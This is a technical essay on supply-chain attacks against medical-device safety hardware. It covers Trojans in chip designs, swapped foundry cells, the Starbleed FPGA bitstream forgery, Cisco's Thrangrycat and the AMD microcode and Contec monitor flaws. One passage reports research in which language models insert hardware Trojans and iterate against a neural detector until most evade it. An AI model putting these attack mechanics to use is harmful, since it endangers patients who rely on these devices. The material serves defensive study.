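| Watches the memory connection | May steal the signing key | Finds no such connection |
| Restores old data | May change a result or measurement | Finds no stored data outside the chip |
| Interrupts the power | Stops the analysis | May reset the timer |
| Goes around the protected part | Needs a stolen key or a forged measurement | Connects the motor to another power source |
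| Tries to reach other patients | Can use one stolen key to impersonate other servers | Has to open each pump |

Engineers can fix the timer problem by making the circuit always wait 45 seconds after powering up before it allows a motor step. Interrupting the power can then only reduce the dose. If the circuit instead allowed a step as soon as it powered up, an attacker who cut its power once a second could get 3,600 steps in an hour, or 180 units of insulin instead of 4.

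The circuit cannot stop an attacker from wiring the motor directly to a battery. Sealing the enforcer, motor driver and motor in one case would slow the attacker down and make tampering visible, but it would also make repairs harder. The body protects an implanted pacemaker better than a manufactured case could, because reaching the circuit requires surgery.

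## Chips, configurations and firmware altered in the supply chain

An attacker who alters the safety chip before the pumps leave the factory could affect every pump of that model, while one who opens a single pump can usually harm only one patient. If every pump were altered, patients would have no correct one to compare theirs with.

The hardware enforcer that makes an insulin pump wait at least 45 seconds between motor steps has no operating system for malware to attack. But many people handle it before it reaches a patient:

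| Stage | Who has access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designers, suppliers of ready-made circuits, makers of design software | Add a secret condition that skips the 45-second wait |
| Manufacture | Foundry staff, or anyone who intercepts the layout files | Replace a few logic cells |
| Configuration (FPGA only) | Anyone who can write to the configuration memory | Change 45 seconds to 1 |
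| Assembly | The company that builds the pump | Fit a counterfeit chip, or wire the motor around the enforcer |
| Delivery | Distributors, couriers, repair companies | Swap the chip or replace the pump's firmware |
| Updates | The manufacturer's staff, or a thief with its signing key | Install malicious software that carries a valid signature |

### Trojans in the design code

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits made during design or manufacture. It usually has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the harm it does. In the enforcer, the payload could be one connection that bypasses the timer, and the trigger could be a particular 64-bit number sent by the main processor. Normal use would almost never produce that number, and a tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need 585 years to try them all.

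Engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog, which look much like program code, and they often buy parts of the design from other companies. An employee of one of those companies could add a Trojan to the code.

Language models make it easier to insert hardware Trojans. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to insert a Trojan into a clean design. A compiler and functional tests checked that the altered design still worked, and a neural network trained to recognize Trojans then examined it. If the network detected the Trojan, the model received the detection log and could try again, up to four times. In the attacker's best case, 68.75% of the Trojans escaped detection. The researchers used GPT-4 because GPT-5 refused such requests.

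They also built a detector that raised the detection rate on the hardest cases from 0% to 60%. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses language models and a dataset of more than 17,000 designs to try to identify both the malicious lines and the type of Trojan. *CITADEL* (2026) is a newer insertion method that guides a language model with CWE, a public catalog of common weaknesses.

A detector that misses 40% of the hardest cases can't show that a chip is safe. A simple enforcer doesn't need such a detector, because a model checker would find any trigger that lets the circuit break the 45-second rule, even a secret 64-bit number. The check works only if the manufacturer runs it on the complete final design, and it does not cover later changes.

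### Swapped cells at the foundry

Most companies that design chips send the layout to a separate factory, called a foundry. Engineers build the layout from standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation. A buffer, for example, passes on a 1 as a 1, and an inverter turns it into a 0. If the enforcer has a signal that becomes 1 after 45 seconds, replacing a buffer on that signal with an inverter would reverse the rule. Tests would quickly reveal this change, but a Trojan that activates only under rare conditions would probably pass them.

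A manufacturer can look for changed cells by photographing the finished chip. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four chips from successive manufacturing generations. One team introduced ten differences per chip between the design files and the silicon, with four added cells and six replaced ones. The other team ground and etched the chips from the back, photographed them with an electron microscope and used software to search for the differences.

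| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Changes found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Time to photograph | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The search found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for an analyst to check by hand. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The chips themselves contained no Trojans. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that the team altered the design files after the foundry had made the chips, which tests the comparison equally well. But the changes were in random places, and a real attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart.

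In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of attack with the same photographs. They compared the positions of vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in each cell. Their method detected every change in the original experiment. But they also found pairs of cells with different functions and identical via patterns, so a sharper photograph of the vias would not help distinguish them. There were five such pairs at 28 nm and one each at 90 and 40 nm. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as a buffer and an inverter.

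They then designed a Trojan for a small processor by swapping such look-alike cells. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor give every program the highest privileges. They simulated the altered processor but did not manufacture it. On a real chip, the change would remove the barrier that protects a dose check from malware.

The remedy is for the designer to leave out cells that inspection could confuse with one another, so that an attacker cannot swap cells without leaving a visible difference. For the 28 nm processor, excluding nine cell types increased area by only 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. Any manufacturer of a safety ASIC that plans to inspect its chips should do the same. This does not protect against a foundry that changes the chemical treatment of the silicon but leaves the cells in place.

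Inspection also destroys the chip. If the foundry changed the whole production run, inspecting one chip may be enough to reveal the change. If someone instead replaced 1% of a shipment with altered chips, inspecting five chips would have only about a 5% chance of finding one (1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>).

An FPGA makes a targeted Trojan harder to build, because the foundry doesn't know what circuit the customer will load. Das, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*, suggest putting a small FPGA block inside an ASIC so that the designer can withhold critical logic from the foundry and load it later. The block could also monitor the rest of the chip for Trojans. Their comparison is only qualitative, and they assume that the block is trustworthy even if the surrounding ASIC is not, which is a strong assumption if the same foundry makes both.

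### How an FPGA loads its circuits

An FPGA's configuration file, the bitstream, contains the entire circuit, including the 45-second limit. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off and reload it from a separate memory chip at every start. On Xilinx's 7-Series, a widely used family, loading an encrypted bitstream works like this:

1. The pump's manufacturer stores a secret AES key in the FPGA and encrypts the bitstream with the same key.
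2. At power-up, the FPGA reads a short unencrypted header, which gives the starting value for decryption and the length of the encrypted part.
3. It decrypts the rest block by block and carries out the commands inside, most of which write data into the circuit.
4. At the end, it computes an authentication code and compares it with the one in the file. If they differ, it resets.

The mistake is in the order of the last two steps, because the FPGA obeys commands before it knows whether they are genuine.

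### Starbleed

In 2020, Ender, Moradi and Paar, in *The Unpatchable Silicon*, used this mistake to break both the secrecy and the integrity of 7-Series bitstreams. The attack is known as Starbleed. It relies on how the encryption links each block to the one before:

*P*ᵢ = AES⁻¹(*K*, *C*ᵢ) ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁

- *P*ᵢ is the decrypted block and *C*ᵢ is the encrypted one.
- *K* is the secret key.
- ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ.

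Flipping a bit in one encrypted block therefore flips the same bit in the next decrypted block. Suppose the blocks are four bits long, AES⁻¹ turns *C*₂ into 1010, and *C*₁ is 1001. The FPGA decrypts the second block as 1010 ⊕ 1001 = 0011, which means "write to the circuit." The attacker knows this command from Xilinx's public documentation and wants 0101, "write to the restart register." The commands differ in the middle two bits, so the attacker flips those bits in *C*₁, making it 1111. The FPGA now decrypts the second block as 1010 ⊕ 1111 = 0101.

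The restart register holds the address from which the FPGA loads its next bitstream. The altered command writes one decrypted 32-bit word to this register. The bitstream then fails authentication and the FPGA resets, but the reset does not clear the register, so the attacker can read the word and move on to the next. Recovering each word takes 7.9 milliseconds, and recovering a mid-sized chip's whole bitstream takes 3 hours and 42 minutes.

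The same trick lets the attacker encrypt a new bitstream without knowing the key. They start with an arbitrary last block, have the FPGA decrypt it, and choose the block before it so that the last block decrypts to the data they want. They repeat this for each earlier block, back to the start of the file. The authentication code does not stop them, because its key is inside the encrypted file and they can choose their own. They could change the 45-second limit to 1 second, and the FPGA would accept the file as genuine.

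Xilinx confirmed the flaw within a day and said that no patch was possible without changing the silicon. The 7-Series accounted for about 35% of the company's revenue in 2018. The newer UltraScale families are not vulnerable to this attack.

Starbleed requires access to the FPGA's configuration port, but not always physical access. In some devices, a microcontroller loads the bitstream, so an attacker who takes over the microcontroller remotely can also use the port. In a pump built this way, the enforcer would depend on the software it is supposed to restrain.

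A public-key signature is better protection, because the chip needs only the public key and holds no secret that could be used to forge a file. *BYOTEE* (Armanuzzaman and Zhao, 2022) describes how this works on chips that combine a processor with an FPGA. Permanent code in the chip verifies the first boot loader, which then verifies the bitstream. The manufacturer still has to choose the right settings. Ender and colleagues cite a flaw in one family of these chips, where the encryption-only start-up mode did not check the boot loader's header.

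### Fifteen bytes in Cisco's trust module

Cisco used an FPGA as the root of trust in many of its routers, switches and firewalls. On the ASR 1001-X router, the FPGA checks the start-up software and resets the main processor after about 100 seconds if the check fails. *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* (Kataria, Housley and colleagues, 2019) showed that the FPGA did not check its own bitstream. The router's operating system could rewrite the memory chip that held the bitstream, and the update tool did not authenticate the new file. The flaw is known as Thrangrycat.

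An attacker needed full administrator rights, which a second flaw in the router's web interface could provide. Kataria and colleagues found the part of the bitstream that controlled the pin used to reset the processor, and disabled the pin by changing 15 bytes, plus some checksums. This was easier than working out the FPGA's logic, since such chips have tens of thousands of logic cells but only 150 to 550 pins. The FPGA could still detect altered software but could no longer reset the processor in response. The change also blocked later updates to the bitstream, so Cisco could not have repaired the router remotely.

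According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, Cisco publicly disputed that the flaw affects its Trust Anchor. Kataria and colleagues have the stronger case, because an attacker who can switch off the reset has defeated the module's main function.

An insulin pump with an unauthenticated bitstream would have the same weakness. An attacker would only need to find the pin that drives the motor and hold it on, and could do this without understanding the dosing rule. Kataria and colleagues recommend a root of trust that nobody can modify.

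### Approving whole jobs on a combined chip

A bedside device might run its AI model on a chip that combines a processor with an FPGA, using an accelerator in the FPGA for the model's arithmetic. An accelerator supplied by another company could be malicious. Salamini, Alonso Salazar and colleagues point out in *A Design Flow to Securely Isolate FPGA Bus Transactions in Heterogeneous SoCs* that an accelerator sets the labels on its own memory requests, including the one that marks a request as coming from TrustZone's secure world. A malicious accelerator could label its requests as secure and overwrite a protected dose check. Their design adds a small circuit that controls these labels and a tool that checks the FPGA design for mistakes. They evaluated it on a railway system with two AI accelerators alongside a safety-critical application.

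WADJET, published in November 2026, addresses the opposite case, in which the accelerator can be trusted but the software controlling it has been compromised. To start a job, the software writes the addresses of the input, the weights and the output into the accelerator's registers, then the matrix sizes, some settings and a start signal. In El-Hadedy's test system, this takes 12 writes. Compromised software could rerun an old job, or change one address so that the accelerator reads another patient's scan.

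In WADJET, a separate circuit board approves each job by encrypting and authenticating all 12 writes together with a sequence number. The processor can reach the accelerator only through a gate in the FPGA. The gate holds each job until it has verified all of it, accepts the job only if its sequence number is higher than the last, records that number as used, and then performs the writes. Verifying the whole job before acting on any of it avoids the mistake that made Starbleed possible.

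Checking each write separately would not be enough. In a software model, El-Hadedy combined the first part of one approved job with the last part of another. Every write was genuine, but the accelerator ran an unapproved mixture in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts. Under WADJET's rule, it ran no unapproved mixtures.

On real hardware running a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 12,600 altered or 2,100 repeated ones. El-Hadedy also proved on the gate's Verilog code that, whatever the inputs, the gate writes nothing to the accelerator until the encryption circuit signals that the job is genuine. The proof holds however that circuit behaves, so it does not show that the circuit's signals are correct. Evidence that they are correct comes from the hardware tests and from test values published by NIST.

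Starting a job took about 13 microseconds instead of 3, which adds 0.5% to 1.4% to a job's time. El-Hadedy did not measure the time the separate board needs to approve and deliver a job, so the timings exclude it. The gate uses about 7% of the lookup tables on a small FPGA.

WADJET approves where the accelerator reads and writes but not the data stored there, so edited model weights at an approved address would pass. Software can also withhold a job. The main limitation for supply-chain attacks is that the gate is part of the bitstream. El-Hadedy assumes untrusted software cannot reset or reconfigure the FPGA, but on the chip used in the tests, software on the processor can do both unless the manufacturer prevents it. The prototype does not include that protection.

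### A signature check with a published key

AMD signs its microcode updates so that its processors will reject updates from anyone else. In February 2025, Google security researchers disclosed a flaw in the signature check, CVE-2024-56161, that let an administrator install microcode AMD had never approved. They demonstrated it by making the processor's random-number instruction always return 4.

A signature protects a file only if an attacker can't make another file with the same hash. AMD had computed the hash with AES-CMAC, which is meant for two parties who share a secret key. Every processor had to contain the key, which turned out to be an example from a NIST publication. Anyone who knows the key can run the calculation backward and choose one block of a malicious file so that the file's hash matches one the processor already accepts.

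This flaw would let a hostile cloud administrator change how the processor carries out instructions inside the scan reader's confidential virtual machine, without bribing an AMD employee or stealing AMD's signing key. AMD has issued new microcode and firmware, and an attestation report can now show whether a server has the fix.

### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported a backdoor in its firmware. The monitor could connect to an internet address written into its code, copy files from there and overwrite its own software without checking who had made the files. The address belonged to a university with no apparent connection to the device. CISA concluded that this was not an ordinary update function, because it had no integrity check and kept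 no record of versions. The monitor also sent patient data to a fixed address.

The security company Claroty replied that the function was probably an insecure design and not a hidden backdoor. The same address appears in the manufacturer's manual, which tells hospitals to assign it to the central monitoring station on their own network. If a hospital had followed the manual, its monitors would contact that station and not the university.

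Claroty's explanation of the address is more convincing, since an attacker would be unlikely to print it in the manual. But the danger to patients is similar either way. Whoever controls the address, on the internet or inside the hospital, could replace the monitor's software and make it display a normal heartbeat for a patient in cardiac arrest. Requiring a valid signature on every update would have prevented this whatever the designers intended, as long as the attacker did not have the signing key.

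### What each defense would miss

| Defense | What it can stop or reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | Files altered in transit or by malware | A malicious file signed by the manufacturer or with a stolen key; a faulty signature check |
| Component inventory | Parts with known flaws | Anything the supplier conceals or doesn't know about |
| Chip inspection | Added or replaced cells in the inspected chips | Trojans in the original design; look-alike cells; chips that nobody inspected |
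| Open designs | Flaws and Trojans in the published code | Changes made at the foundry |
| Two unlike suppliers | A Trojan or flaw in one supplier's part | Parts both suppliers share; the same wrong rule in both |

Signed updates are the most useful first step, because remote attackers are far more common than dishonest foundries. Signed updates also need rollback protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes chips that provide this protection by storing a version number in secure memory.

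An inventory shortens the search for affected devices after an attack, though it does not prevent the attack. Another company sold the Contec monitor as the Epsimed MN-120, so a hospital whose inventory listed only the brand on the case would have overlooked it.

Open designs let outsiders look for flaws, but this helps only if someone does. Ender and colleagues note that Starbleed was visible in Xilinx's public documentation, yet the chips were in wide use before anyone reported it. An open design is most convincing when the manufacturer also inspects finished chips against it, since each method catches some problems that the other misses.

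Attestation would not reveal most of these attacks, because the hospital's verifier can check only that the measurement is on the approved list and that the signature is valid. A Trojan in the processor's security circuit could report the approved measurement whatever software is running. The chip would sign this false report with its genuine key, making it identical to a correct one. DDRop produced the same kind of false report by interfering with the memory of an unaltered chip. The hospital could add another chip to measure the first, but it would have to trust the second chip in the same way. A manufacturer that keeps copies of its chips' keys could also sign false reports without altering any hardware.

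Using two different suppliers avoids relying on a single root of trust. A pump could have two enforcers in series, an FPGA and an ASIC from different companies, and the motor would move only if both allowed it. If each has a 1% chance of containing a Trojan and the two are independent, the chance that both do is 0.01%. They would be less independent if the same foundry made both or if both included the same purchased circuit.

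The arrangement also makes it easier to stop treatment, because either enforcer can now block the motor. The chance that at least one contains a Trojan is 1.99%, nearly twice as high as with a single chip. This trade-off is reasonable for an insulin pump, where an overdose is more urgent than a missed dose and an alarm can warn the patient. It would be a poor one for a pacemaker, because a patient who depends on it could die if either chip blocked the pulses.
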